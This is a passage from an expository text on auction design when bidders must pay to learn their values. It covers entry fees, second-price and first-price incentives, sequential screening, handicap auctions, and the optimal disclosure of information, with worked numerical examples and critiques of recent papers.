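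*Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* argues that if learning costs are strictly convex, efficient learning is unique and identical bidders choose the same experiment. The argument relies on expected surplus being linear in all the bidders' experiments jointly, but it is linear only in each bidder's experiment separately. In the 0-or-2 example, averaging the two efficient outcomes would have each bidder learn half the time, which lowers the surplus after costs from 1.3 to 1.175. The average would still be worse if costs were slightly convex. Tian (2008) gives a narrower result for second-price auctions. Under a condition on the benefit of extra information, identical bidders have only one equilibrium, in which they all learn equally.

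### Learning one after another

The efficiency result compares plans in which bidders decide simultaneously whether to learn their values. Bidders can sometimes save money by learning in turn. Suppose the 0-or-2 example also has a third bidder, whose value is known to be 1.2. If A and B decide simultaneously, the highest surplus after costs is 1.4, whether one or both of them learn. If A learns first and B learns only when A's value is 0, the surplus is 1.5, because B doesn't pay to learn when A's value is 2 and A should get the good.

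Open bidding can achieve some of this saving. Compte and Jehiel (2000), in *On the virtues of the ascending price auction*, consider an auction in which one bidder can pay to refine her estimate at any time. An ascending auction produces a higher expected surplus than a sealed second-price auction, and more revenue if there are enough bidders. While more than two bidders remain, she stays in even after the price passes her current estimate, since she can still investigate later if her rivals drop out.

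*Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (2016) describes a fully efficient version of the VCG rule. Bidders report their learning costs and value distributions, and the seller tells them in what order to inspect the good. Each bidder pays the expected loss that her participation causes the others. The paper gives reasons to doubt that sellers would use this rule, partly because bidders could manipulate their reports to raise or lower what rivals pay. It recommends a descending-price auction, which is simpler and approximately efficient.

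### First-price auctions and reserve prices

Other auction rules give the right incentive to learn only under special conditions. Bergemann, Shi and Välimäki (2008), in *Information Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions*, credit Stegeman (1996) with showing that first-price and second-price auctions give the same, efficient incentive when values are private and independent. If bidders are identical and learn in secret, Myerson's result implies that a bidder with a given value expects the same gain in both auctions, so a more accurate estimate is worth the same to her in both.

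The equality can fail when rivals see who has learned. In the 0-or-2 example, suppose B knows that A has learned her value. In a first-price auction, B then bids low in the hope that A's value is 0. She bids essentially nothing three quarters of the time and never more than 1/2. A can therefore win at a low price when her value is 2, and her expected gain from learning is 0.75. But B outbids her in about 11% of the cases where A's value is 2, so the surplus rises by only 0.446. If learning cost 0.6, A would pay for it even though the cost exceeds the rise in surplus. In a second-price auction, A's gain stays at 0.5, because B bids 1 whatever B knows about A.

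Persico (2000), in *Information Acquisition in Auctions*, finds that when values are affiliated, bidders have a stronger incentive to learn in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction. Affiliation roughly means that a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely, so what a bidder learns about her own value also helps her predict rival bids. Those predictions are particularly useful in a first-price auction, where she pays her own bid and wants to beat her rivals by as little as possible.

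A reserve price changes the incentive to learn even in a second-price auction. With a reserve of 1 in the 0-or-2 example, A still gains 0.5 by learning first, but B now has a reason to learn too. If she stays uninformed and A's value is 0, she pays 1 for a good worth 1 on average and gains nothing. If she learns, she can decline a good that is worthless to her, and she gains 1 in the quarter of cases where her value is 2 and A's is 0. Her learning is worth 0.25 to her but nothing to society. At a cost of 0.2 both bidders learn, and the surplus after costs falls to 1.1. The seller earns 1, which is twice as much as when one bidder learns and there is no reserve, but less than the 1.3 available from early fees and a draw.

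A reserve of 1.8 discourages learning instead. An uninformed bidder will not pay that much, and a bidder who learns gains at most 0.2 half the time. Her expected gain is therefore at most 0.1, which does not cover the 0.2 cost of learning, so nobody learns and the good stays unsold.

### When one bidder's findings matter to the others

The proof fails if what one bidder learns affects the value of the good to her rivals. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of companies bidding to take over another firm. Each may hire consultants to find out how well the target would fit its business. If the bidders compete in the same market, the answer also matters to the others.

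In their main model the good is worth

uᵢ = θᵢ + α × (the sum of the other bidders' θ)

to bidder i, where θᵢ is something that she can learn and α measures how much it matters to everyone else. With α = 0, values are private. With α = 1, the good is worth the same to everybody. A generalised VCG rule awards the good to the bidder with the highest θ. If the runner-up's θ is y, the winner pays what the good would be worth to her if her own θ were also y, so she keeps θᵢ − y. But giving her the good instead of the runner-up adds only (1 − α)(θᵢ − y) to the surplus, because a high θᵢ makes the good worth more to the runner-up as well. The social gain from learning is therefore 1 − α times the private gain.

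Suppose two bidders, A and B, each have a θ of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and α is 1/2. If neither learns, the good is worth 1.5 to each on average, and the winner pays 1.5. If A learns that her θ is 2, she gets a good worth 2.5 to her and pays 1.5. If she learns that it is 0, B gets the good, which is then worth 1 to B. A's learning therefore raises the average surplus by 0.25, to 1.75, but A herself gains 0.5 on average because the combined share of B and the seller falls from 1.5 to 1.25. If learning costs 0.4, A learns even though this reduces the surplus after costs by 0.15.

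| α | First learner's gain | Increase in surplus |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

When α is negative, good news for one bidder is bad news for the others, and bidders have too little reason to learn.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that when α is positive, at least as many bidders learn in equilibrium as should. The proof also requires that learning be worth less to a bidder the more of her rivals have learned, and they give an example where this fails. Two bidders each have a θ distributed uniformly between −5 and 1, α is 1/2, and the seller may keep the good. If one bidder is uninformed, the good is never worth selling, whatever the other discovers, so learning is useless to a bidder whose rival doesn't learn. At a cost of 0.01 each, both should learn, but in equilibrium both may stay uninformed.

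For some goods, part of the value is the same for every bidder and part differs between bidders. If bidders can investigate the two parts separately, they learn the right amount about their own part and too much about the shared one.

A seller who controls access to the information can correct excessive learning with an entry fee, much as the seller in Levin and Smith's model discourages entry when the good has the same value for everybody. If bidders learn on their own, a fee may also drive away uninformed bidders who should take part. If bidders' information were correlated, the seller could use other remedies based on what rivals report.

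Mezzetti (2003), in *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, restores the right incentive by asking for a second report after the sale. The winner reports what the good turned out to be worth to her, and the seller pays that amount to each of the other bidders, less a fixed charge. In the example with α = 1/2, A receives either the good or a sum equal to its value to B. Before the fixed charge, this averages 1.75 if she learns and 1.5 if neither bidder does, so her gain from learning is 0.25, the same as society's. B's second report affects only A's payment, so B has no reason to lie but also no reason to tell the truth, and a small bribe from A could undermine the scheme.

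### When bidders can change their rivals' values

Besides learning, bidders can take actions before an auction such as research, patent control, headhunting and negative campaigns (Matsushima and Noda 2020, *Mechanism Design with General Ex-Ante Investments*). The argument for efficient learning also covers actions that affect only the bidder's own value. But if an action affects her rivals' values, she can change W₋ᵢ, and she gains under the usual VCG payment by making it smaller.

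For example, suppose A values a good at 2 and B values it at 1. A wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If A can spend 0.3 to make the good worthless to B, perhaps by hiring away the staff who would have used it, she pays nothing for the good and her net gain rises to 1.7, but total surplus falls by 0.3. A also has no reason to help B. If she spent 0.5 to raise B's value to 3, the surplus after costs would rise from 2 to 2.5, but B would win the auction and A would be left with a loss of 0.5. Krähmer and Strausz (2007), in *VCG mechanisms and efficient ex ante investments with externalities*, had already found that the usual payment generally fails when each bidder has one kind of investment to choose.

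Matsushima and Noda replace W₋ᵢ with a constant, as in Groves's franchise price. Bidder i pays

pᵢ = Fᵢ − S₋ᵢ(a),

where S₋ᵢ(a) is the others' total value from the chosen allocation and Fᵢ is a fixed fee. Her gain before the cost of her actions is then W − Fᵢ. In the example, harming B would leave W at 2 and cost A 0.3, so she does not do it. Helping B would raise W to 3 for 0.5, so she does.

They also prove that if bidders can shift the probabilities of the possible values in every direction, no other payment rule makes both actions and allocation efficient. With a constant fee, a small change from the efficient action gains a bidder as much as it costs her. If the fee varied with her rivals' values, she could profit from a small change that made a low fee more likely. When bidders have fewer ways to influence values, more payment rules achieve efficiency.

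When there is one good and the fee is constant, the winner pays nothing beyond the fee, and the seller pays each loser the winner's value. Matsushima and Noda suggest running this as an open auction. Everyone pays the fee, and the price starts high and falls until someone claims the good. Each of the others then receives that price as compensation. A bidder does best to claim the good when the price reaches her value, since at any higher price she would rather have the compensation.

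With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], the compensation averages 2/3. How much the seller can charge to cover it depends on when bidders can still withdraw. The table excludes the cost of any earlier actions.

| Last moment at which a bidder can withdraw | Highest fee for each bidder | Revenue after compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Before she learns her value | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| After she learns her value | 1/2 | 1/3 |
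| After all values are known | 0 | −2/3 |

If bidders commit themselves before learning their values, the seller still collects the whole surplus. If they can withdraw once they know their own values, the fee can be at most 1/2, the compensation that a bidder with value 0 expects. Revenue is then the same as in a second-price auction without a fee. If they can withdraw at the end, the seller cannot charge a fee, since both values might be 0, and must fund the compensation, while a second-price auction would still earn 1/3.

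The seller must commit to the constant fee before bidders act. Matsushima and Noda point out that once they have acted, the seller would prefer the usual VCG payment because it brings in more revenue, and bidders who expected this switch would choose inefficient actions.

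## Bidders who already hold a private estimate when the fee falls due

A company that bids for an oil field or a rival firm usually has some idea of what the asset is worth before it pays to see the data. If some bidders are more optimistic than others when the entry fee falls due, a fee based on the average bidder drives away the pessimists, and a fee low enough to keep them leaves the others with a rent.

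### The most pessimistic buyer caps the fee

Suppose a single buyer's value for a good, minus the seller's cost, is v + z. She already knows v, which is uniform on [0,1]. She learns z, which is uniform on [−1,1] and independent of v, only after paying any fee. If v + z is negative, the seller should keep the good. Prices below are also net of the seller's cost, so at a price of zero the buyer pays exactly that cost.

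With the right to buy at a price of zero, a buyer with estimate v expects to gain

(1 + v)²/4.

The right is worth 1/4 to the most pessimistic buyer, 1 to the most optimistic, and 7/12 on average. If the buyer did not know v either, the seller could charge 7/12 for the right and collect the whole surplus. Because the buyer does know v, the seller can charge at most 1/4 if every type is to accept. At that fee, the good still changes hands whenever it should, but the buyer keeps an average surplus of 1/3.

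No other payment scheme earns the seller more if trade must be efficient. Under efficient trade, a buyer with estimate v buys with probability (1 + v)/2. By Myerson's incentive argument, her expected gain must rise with v at that rate, so it exceeds the gain of the most pessimistic buyer by v/2 + v²/4. This excess averages 1/3, which leaves the seller at most 7/12 − 1/3 = 1/4. Krishna and Perry use the same logic to show that no efficient mechanism earns the seller more than the VCG rule plus the largest charge that each bidder's worst-off type will accept.

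A seller who accepts some inefficiency can raise the fee. At a fee of 4/9, buyers with v below 1/3 stay out and the rest still trade efficiently. Revenue rises to 8/27 (about 0.296), the most a flat fee can earn when the price is zero.

### A menu of options

The seller can stop optimists from paying the fee meant for pessimists by letting pessimists in but charging them a price on top of the fee if they buy. This is less crude than excluding pessimists altogether.

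Suppose the seller sets a price p for buyers with estimate v. They no longer buy when the good is worth less than p to them, which wastes p²/4 on average. But the price also makes their contract less attractive to more optimistic buyers, who expect to buy more often. The probability of a purchase falls by p/2, and the rent of every buyer with a higher estimate falls at the same rate. A share 1 − v of buyers have higher estimates, so the seller saves (1 − v)p/2 in rents. The saving exceeds the waste by the most when

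p = 1 − v.

The seller therefore offers a menu of options. A buyer who reports v pays a fee of v²/2, learns z, and may then buy the good at a price of 1 − v. The menu runs from a free option with a price of 1 (v = 0) to an option with a fee of 1/2 and a price of 0 (v = 1).

Each type picks the option meant for her. A buyer with estimate v who takes the option meant for w expects to gain

(v + w)²/4 − w²/2.

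A buyer who chooses w = v gains v²/2. Any other choice reduces her gain by (v − w)²/4. For example, a buyer with v = 0.8 gains 0.32 from her own option and 0.28 from the one meant for 0.4. The cheaper option saves her 0.24 in fees but raises the price she faces from 0.2 to 0.6.

The fees bring in 1/6 on average and the prices another 1/6, so the seller earns 1/3. Total surplus falls from 7/12 to 1/2.

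| Seller's policy | Expected surplus | Expected revenue | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 1/4, price of 0 | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Fee of 4/9, price of 0 | 0.469 | 0.296 | 0.173 |
| Fee of 0.16, price of 0.4 | 0.491 | 0.320 | 0.171 |
| Menu of options | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Price of 3/4, no fee, buyer already knows z | 0.443 | 0.281 | 0.161 |
| Price of 1/2, no fee, buyer never learns z | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

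The third row shows the best contract for a seller who offers only one fee and one price. It excludes buyers with v below 0.2 and earns 96% of what the menu earns. In this example, therefore, most of the menu's improvement over a flat fee comes from adding a price, and offering a choice of contracts adds little.

The menu works only if the seller sticks to it. A buyer with v = 1/4 holds an option to buy at 3/4. If the good turns out to be worth 1/2 to her, she will not use the option, and the seller would like to offer her a discount. But buyers who expected discounts would choose the free option and wait. Buyers must also be unable to reclaim the fee, since a buyer with v = 1/2 loses her fee of 1/8 half the time.

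### Tickets with and without refunds

An option with fee c and price p is the same as a ticket that costs c + p and can be returned for p. *Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 1998) studies menus of such contracts for a seller facing one buyer, with airline tickets as the main example.

Suppose that half of an airline's potential passengers are leisure travellers, who value a trip at $600 for certain. The other half are business travellers, for whom it is worth either $1,000 or nothing, with equal probability. An extra passenger costs the airline almost nothing. If the airline waits until everyone knows whether they want to fly, its best price is $600, which brings in $45,000 from every 100 potential passengers. It can instead sell two tickets in advance, one for $600 without a refund and one for $1,000 with a full refund. Leisure travellers take the first and business travellers the second,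 and revenue rises to $55,000. (Courty and Li put the gain at one third, but that would require all the business travellers to fly.)

The airline collects the whole surplus even though passengers know their own types. Business travellers do not want the cheap ticket because it costs $600 and the trip is worth only $500 to them on average. The two groups differ mainly in how uncertain they are, and a refund is worth much more to people who may not travel.

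When the types overlap more, the airline usually has to distort someone's contract. Courty and Li distinguish two cases. If some buyers tend to have higher values, as in the v + z example, the seller charges the others too high a price and they buy too seldom. If buyers have the same average value but differ in how uncertain they are, the seller's cost determines whether the distortion makes them buy too often or too seldom. When the cost is below the average value, the seller gives the more certain buyers a refund smaller than the cost of serving them. Some of them then travel even though the trip is worth less to them than the seat costs the airline. The small refund makes their ticket less attractive to the uncertain buyers, who would want to cancel more often.

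In both cases, the type most attracted by the other's contract, such as the most optimistic buyer in the example, gets an undistorted contract. She can consume at a price equal to the seller's cost, and nobody above her could profit from imitating her.

### How much the early estimate reveals

Courty and Li find that the distortion depends on how strongly a buyer's early information predicts her value. Uncertainty that all buyers share does not affect it. If z ranged over [−2,2] instead of [−1,1], the fees would change but the best prices would still be 1 − v.

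To vary how informative the estimate is, let the buyer's value be

1/2 + a(v − 1/2) + z,

where a lies between 0 and 1. When a is 0, v is irrelevant and the buyer has no useful private information. When a is 1, this is the example above. The best price becomes a(1 − v), so it falls to zero as the early estimate loses its meaning.

| a | Surplus under efficient trade | Revenue from the best flat fee, price of 0 | Revenue from the best menu |
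|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| 0.25 | 0.564 | 0.473 | 0.478 |
| 0.5 | 0.568 | 0.391 | 0.411 |
| 0.75 | 0.574 | 0.326 | 0.363 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.296 | 0.333 |

Even slight private information prevents the seller from collecting the whole surplus. When a = 0.25, about 15% of the surplus goes to the buyer or is lost under the best menu. But the flat fee earns 99% of what that menu earns, and it excludes nobody, so trade remains efficient. A seller whose buyers know little at the start therefore gains little by giving up the efficient allocation.

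### Separating old information from new

In these examples, v and z are independent, so it is obvious which part of the value is news to the buyer. The new part is often harder to identify because the buyer's information overlaps with what the seller can reveal. For example, the seller of an oil field may control a drilling test that measures the oil directly, but an oil company may have its own rough survey that already predicts much of what the test will show.

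Eső and Szentes separate the two by looking at where the true value V falls among the values that the buyer thought possible. Let H(V | v) be the probability, given her estimate v, that her value is at most V. They define the new part of the seller's information as

s = H(V | v).

If s is 0.9, the buyer had a 90% chance of a lower value, given her estimate v. Whatever her estimate, s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so knowing v doesn't help predict s. A buyer who knows v and learns s can calculate her value, V = u(v, s). In the v + z example, s is (1 + z)/2.

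Now imagine a seller who could see s, but not v, after announcing the rules. Its only problem would be to make buyers report v honestly. For each buyer it would calculate an adjusted virtual value,

W = u(v, s) − [(1 − F(v))/f(v)] × ∂u/∂v,

where F and f describe the distribution of estimates. The last factor measures how much a slightly higher estimate adds to the buyer's value when s stays the same. Expected revenue is highest if the buyer with the highest W gets the good, or nobody does when every W is negative.

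A real seller cannot see s and can only let buyers see it. The main result of Eső and Szentes is that a seller who releases all its information can reach the same allocation and expected revenue as if it had observed s. Buyers still earn rents on their initial estimates, but none on what they learn from the seller.

In the example, a seller who saw z could post a price of (1 + z)/2. Buyers with v of at least (1 − z)/2 would accept, and revenue would average 1/3. The menu of options earns the same average revenue without the seller seeing z.

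The proof has to cover a buyer who lies twice. Suppose she understates v at the start. When she then learns s, she does best to misreport it too, so that the two reports together imply her true value. The only lasting effect of the first lie is that the seller treats her as a buyer with a lower v. Eső and Szentes show that a buyer treated this way wins no more often at the same true value, and that this is enough to make the first lie unprofitable. A buyer's expected gain then rises with v exactly as it would if the seller could see s, so the surplus is also divided as it would be in that case.

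Besides risk neutrality and independence between buyers, the argument needs several assumptions. A higher estimate makes high values more likely, and the ratio (1 − F)/f never rises with v. The other two assumptions concern how old and new information combine:

- A given improvement in s adds no more to the value of an optimistic buyer than to that of a pessimistic one.
- If we raise a buyer's estimate and lower s so that her value stays the same, a further rise in the estimate adds no more to her value than before.

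Both conditions hold when the new information is added to the estimate, or when values and estimates are normally distributed. Eső and Szentes show by example that neither condition is necessary. Their general model also assumes that any value is possible whatever the estimate. The v + z example violates this assumption, but an earlier version of the paper, *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions* (Eső and Szentes, 2002), proves the result for added information with any range.

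### The handicap auction

With several bidders, the menu of options becomes what Eső and Szentes call a handicap auction:

1. The seller publishes a list of premiums and the fee for each. A smaller premium costs more.
2. Each bidder, knowing only her estimate, buys a premium.
3. The seller lets every bidder learn her value.
4. The bidders take part in a second-price auction without a reserve price. The winner pays the second-highest bid, or zero if that bid is negative, plus her own premium.

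In the last round a bidder does best to bid her value minus her premium, for the same reason she would bid her value in an ordinary second-price auction. If the seller sets the premium for estimate v at (1 − F(v))/f(v) times ∂u/∂v, her bid equals her adjusted virtual value, and the right bidder wins. This version requires ∂u/∂v to be constant. It is 1 in the v + z example, and with normally distributed values it is the weight the bidder puts on her own early signal when she combines it with what everybody knows.

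Suppose two bidders, A and B, have values of the form v + z, with the same distributions as before. Each can buy a premium of 1 − v for a fee of

v²/4 + v³/6 − v⁴/24.

Suppose A's private estimate is v = 0.8 and B's is v = 0.4. A pays a fee of 0.228 for a premium of 0.2, and B pays a fee of 0.050 for a premium of 0.6. A then learns that her value is 0.8, and B learns that hers is 0.85. Each bids her value minus her premium, so A bids 0.6 and B bids 0.25. A wins, although B values the good slightly more, and pays B's bid plus her own premium, 0.45 in total, on top of her fee.

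When bidders' values come from the same distribution, a reserve price wastes value only by leaving the good unsold. In the handicap auction, the good can also go to a bidder who doesn't value it most, because the seller favours bidders whose initial estimates were high.

| Two bidders | Expected surplus | Expected revenue | Bidders' total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG auction, no fee | 0.883 | 0.283 | 0.600 |
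| VCG auction, largest fee that every type pays | 0.883 | 0.492 | 0.392 |
| Handicap auction | 0.800 | 0.567 | 0.233 |

The second row shows the most that a seller who must allocate efficiently can collect. Each bidder pays a fee of 0.104, which is what a bidder with v = 0 expects to gain from the VCG auction. If the bidders had not known v, the seller would have collected the full 0.883 with fees of 0.3 each.

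Adding bidders lowers the fees but not the premiums, which depend only on how estimates are distributed. The fees fall because a bidder gains less from a good position when she has more rivals. For a buyer with v = 1, the fee is 0.5 when she is alone and 0.375 with one rival. Eső and Szentes found the same pattern in a simulation with one, two and five bidders. They drew 100,000 random sets of estimates and new information, and calculated the fees from how often each type would win. They suggest that sellers could calculate their own fees this way.

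The handicap disappears in one of their examples. A buyer's value V has the distribution function V² on [0,1], and her estimate v is drawn uniformly between 0 and V. The adjusted virtual value is then (3V − 1)/2, which depends only on V. The seller therefore needs no menu and can charge everyone the same fee, with a price of 1/3 for a single buyer or a reserve price of 1/3 for several. With one buyer, the fee is 2/9 and total revenue is 0.519. If the good sells, it goes to the highest bidder, so the mechanism differs from the efficient auction with a flat fee only in its reserve price.

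Some real contracts resemble these schemes. Eső and Szentes mention options on film sequels and the sale of the Antamina mine in Peru, where bids included payments that depended on what further exploration showed. They caution against describing the fees as the price of the information, because its value to a bidder depends on the auction she will use it in, and the seller designs both together.

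### Choosing whom to inform

So far, informing a bidder has cost the seller nothing. In practice the seller may have to prepare data, arrange site visits and answer questions. Suppose that in the one-buyer example the seller spends 0.04 if it lets the buyer learn z, and that it can show her either all of z or nothing.

A buyer with estimate v who inspects the good contributes v² to expected revenue, after subtracting the rents she creates for more optimistic types. The seller should therefore turn away buyers with v below 0.2, for whom v² is less than the cost of inspection. Buyers with v above 0.8 are so likely to want the good that the seller earns more by selling it to them without inspection, at a price of 1/2. Only buyers with v between 0.2 and 0.8 inspect, and each pays 0.02 more for her option than when inspection was free. Revenue is 0.304, compared with 0.293 if the seller let everybody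 inspect.

This shortlist is stricter than efficiency requires. Even a buyer with v = 0 would add 0.25 to the surplus by inspecting the good and buying it at cost, far more than the 0.04 cost of inspection. The seller excludes her to reduce the surplus it must leave to other buyers. In Ozbek's model, bidders with private estimates also choose how much to learn, so the seller must influence that choice.

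### Choosing how much to reveal

Eső and Szentes concluded that the seller should release everything it can. Later work has found two reasons to release less.

The first arises when there are only a few types of buyer. Krähmer and Strausz (2015), in *Ex post information rents in sequential screening*, show that the seller must then leave buyers a rent on their new information too, to stop each buyer from combining a lie about the old information with a lie about the new.

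Suppose that two thirds of buyers have v = 0 (pessimists), one third have v = 1/2 (optimists), and z is uniform on [−1,1] as before. A seller who could see z would earn 0.281. The best menu of options earns only 0.260 if buyers learn z. The menu offers pessimists a price of 1/4, so they buy when z is at least 1/4. An optimist who took their option would also buy when z is between −1/4 and 1/4, because her value is higher by 1/2. These extra purchases would be worth 0.0625 to her on average, so the seller has to leave her that much more to keep her from switching. When estimates vary continuously, a buyer can always take the option meant for someone with a slightly lower estimate, but the extra purchases this allows are worth almost nothing to her.

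In the two-type case the seller can recover the loss by telling pessimists less. It tells them only whether z is at least 1/4 and charges them 0.625 for the good, the average value of z when the answer is yes. An optimist posing as a pessimist would get the same answer and could no longer pick out the extra cases in which she would like to buy. Optimists still learn z in full, pay a fee of 0.375 and get the good at cost. Revenue returns to 0.281.

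The second reason applies even when types are continuous. *Discriminatory Information Disclosure* (Li and Shi, 2017) proves that a seller can earn more by giving different types different amounts of information than by disclosing everything. The paper concludes that splitting the seller's signal into an old and a new part is useful elsewhere but generally not valid for this problem.

The original one-buyer example shows how a seller can earn more than the supposed maximum of 1/3. Suppose the good is an oil field, v comes from the buyer's own survey, and the seller's test measures the net value V = v + z directly. The seller charges no fee, lets the buyer learn only whether V is positive, and offers the field at a price of 1/2. If V is positive, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 + v, so it averages at least 1/2 and every type buys. If V is not positive, no type buys. The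 allocation is therefore efficient, and the field sells three quarters of the time, so the seller earns 0.375 on average. The buyer gains 0.208 on average, compared with 0.167 under the menu of options.

This is consistent with the calculation behind the figure of 1/3, which limits what a seller can earn by releasing facts about z. What a buyer learns about z from a test of V depends on her type. A buyer with v = 0 learns whether z is positive, while a buyer with v = 1 learns nothing, since her value is never negative. The seller can tailor the information this way without asking the buyer to report v, so the buyer cannot distort it by lying. A seller who can disclose only z, such as a car dealer who can reveal a car's colour but knows nothing of the buyer's other tastes, cannot run such a test.

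The best disclosure is still hard to determine in general. *Optimal Discriminatory Disclosure* (Guo, Li and Shi, 2025) solves a case with two types, in which high values are relatively more likely for the high type. Under some further conditions, the best disclosure lets each type learn only whether her value lies in a certain interval, and one type's interval contains the other's. The high type learns whether her value exceeds the seller's cost, as in the oil-field example, so she buys exactly when trade is efficient.

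A seller who cannot charge for information at all has a stronger reason to withhold it. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions* (Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues, 2022) studies a second-price auction without fees, in which bidders initially know nothing about their own values. This resembles online advertising, where a publisher knows more about the viewer than the advertisers do. If all bidders receive the same kind of information, the seller should reveal low values exactly but tell bidders with high values only that their values are above some threshold. These bidders then bid the same amount, so if there are at least two of them, the winner pays its full bid.

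With two bidders, the best threshold is the lowest possible value, so the seller reveals nothing. For values uniform on [0,1], both bid 1/2, and revenue is 1/2 instead of the 1/3 under full disclosure. With three bidders, the seller reveals only values in the lowest quarter of the distribution and earns 0.553 instead of the 0.5 under full disclosure. With an early entry fee, the seller could disclose everything and earn 2/3 with two bidders and 3/4 with three.

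## Charging bidders according to what they choose to learn

Bidders often decide how much to learn, at a cost that only they know. One oil company may have staff geologists, while another must hire consultants. A seller that can see what bidders do can charge an information fee that depends on how much each bidder chooses to learn. But bidders already have the right incentive to learn under the VCG rule, and a charge on learning weakens it. The seller gains only if the amount the charge takes from bidders exceeds the surplus lost.

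### Registering an experiment

The working paper *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning*, which Kemal Ozbek released in December 2025, describes a sale to bidders who each have two pieces of private information. One is s, which fixes the value a bidder expects before she learns anything. The other is r, which scales her cost of learning. The sale has three steps:

1. Each bidder reports r and s, registers an experiment and pays a fee. The experiment's average estimate must match the s she reported.
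2. She runs the experiment at her own expense and obtains an estimate of her value.
3. The bidders take part in an auction.

Lemma 1 of the paper concerns the third step. It applies to any auction, any fees, and any rule that assigns experiments to types. Suppose the seller switches to a second-price auction without a reserve price, keeps the experiments, and adjusts the fee for each experiment by the change in what a bidder who has run it expects to gain from the auction. Every bidder is then as well off as before, whether she reports honestly or lies, so her incentives do not change. The total surplus cannot fall, because the good now goes to the bidder with the highest estimate, and the seller receives any increase. For instance, with two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], the seller recovers the 1/12 in expected surplus that is lost under a reserve price of 1/2.

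### Why the fee cannot depend on r

The paper then lets each bidder choose any experiment consistent with her reported s, so her report of r does not affect which experiments she can run. If the fee depended on the reported r, everyone with the same s would report the r with the lowest fee. The fee can therefore depend only on s, and we write it as τ(s).

Two limits apply to τ(s). Let Φ(r, s) be the most that a bidder of type (r, s) can expect to gain before the fee. Learning is most expensive for a bidder with r = 1, and she must still be willing to take part, so

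τ(s) ≤ Φ(1, s).

Bidders must also not want to report some other s′. Let H(s, s′) be what a bidder with s loses before fees by reporting s′, taking the value of r for which this loss is smallest. Then

τ(s) ≤ τ(s′) + H(s, s′).

The highest fees that satisfy both limits solve a shortest-path problem, like finding the quickest route on a road map. Suppose s can be low, middle or high. Bidders with r = 1 would pay at most 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60 respectively. A middle bidder loses 0.08 by reporting low, and a high bidder loses 0.12 by reporting middle or 0.30 by reporting low. The low fee is then 0.10. The middle fee is 0.18, because at any higher fee a middle bidder would report low. For the high fee the seller compares four routes:

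| Route to the high fee | Total |
|---|---|
| Participation limit for high | 0.60 |
| Low, then high | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Middle, then high | 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.37 |
| Low, then middle, then high | 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.30 |

The shortest route gives a fee of 0.30. The paper calls this the chain-closure fee because a chain of other reports limits each report's fee.

A shortest route exists only if no loop of misreports has a negative total length. The paper rules out such loops by taking every H to be non-negative, but its assumptions do not imply that H is non-negative. The paper allows a bidder to register, at a cost, an experiment with a higher average than her own s. In its sample cost function, every experiment is free to a bidder with r = 0, so before fees such a bidder would gain by reporting a higher s.

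### Does the seller want efficient learning?

Theorem 1 states that a VCG auction with free choice of experiments and chain-closure fees maximises both revenue and welfare. When bidders choose experiments freely before a VCG auction, efficient learning is an equilibrium, so the welfare claim holds where these fees exist. The revenue claim relies on Lemma 1, which holds the experiments fixed. The lemma shows that the seller should allocate the good efficiently after any given amount of learning, but it does not show how much learning the seller wants.

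The two bidders who each value a good at 0 or 2 with equal probability provide a test. Suppose learning costs r/2, where each bidder's r is private and uniform on [0,1]. Before costs, a bidder who learns gains 1/2 on average, while one who does not gains 1/2 only if her rival learns. If the rival learns with probability q, learning is therefore worth (1 − q)/2, and a bidder learns when

r/2 ≤ (1 − q)/2, or r ≤ 1 − q.

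Since r is uniform, the probability of learning equals the cutoff, so q = 1 − q and both are 1/2. Bidders with r above 1/2 do not learn. They gain 1/2 with probability 1/2, so the highest flat fee that everyone will pay is 1/4.

The auction earns 1 when neither bidder learns, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1/2 otherwise, for an average of 0.625. The fees bring in another 0.5, so revenue is 1.125. The winner's value averages 1 when neither bidder learns and 1.5 otherwise, or 1.375 overall. The two bidders together spend 0.125 on learning, so welfare (the surplus after these costs) is 1.25, the highest that any pair of cutoffs gives.

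Now suppose the seller charges 1/6 for entry and another 1/6 for learning. A bidder learns if r/2 + 1/6 ≤ (1 − q)/2, which makes the cutoff 1/3. A bidder who does not learn gains 1/2 with probability 1/3, so she is just willing to pay the entry fee. Neither bidder learns with probability 4/9, and the auction earns

4/9 × 1 + 5/9 × 1/2 = 0.722.

Entry fees add 0.333 to the seller's revenue and learning fees add 0.111, bringing it to 1.167. The winner's value averages 1.278 and learning costs 0.056, so welfare is 1.222. The seller earns more than under free choice, even though welfare is lower.

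With a learning fee of x and the highest entry fee that everyone will pay, welfare is 1.25 − x² and revenue is

1.125 + x/2 − 3x²/2,

which is highest at x = 1/6. A small fee on learning works like a small entry fee when bidders' entry costs are private: it hardly reduces the surplus but takes money from everyone who still learns.

This example is a new calculation, not one from the literature. It allows only full learning or none, whereas Ozbek's bidders can choose among many experiments. Adding an experiment that reveals a bidder's value with probability y, at a cost of yr/2, would not change the result, because its benefits and costs are both proportional to y. The reasoning about small fees also applies to finer choices, as long as the surplus is at a smooth maximum.

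The better scheme also fits the paper's own definition of a mechanism, which lets both the assigned experiment and the fee depend on r. Bidders with r up to 1/3 learn and pay a total of 1/3, and the others pay 1/6. Nobody wants to report a different r, because that would change the experiment as well as the fee. The proof that fees cannot depend on r assumes that bidders choose their experiments freely, which excludes such schemes.

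### The virtual learning cost

The seller's choice follows from the same kind of calculation as Myerson's virtual value. If the seller lets a bidder with cost scale r learn, every bidder with a lower r can claim to have that r and pocket the difference in cost. A share F(r) of bidders have lower costs, against a density of f(r) at r itself. In *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning*, from November 2026, Ozbek shows that revenue therefore depends on a virtual cost scale of

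r + F(r)/f(r),

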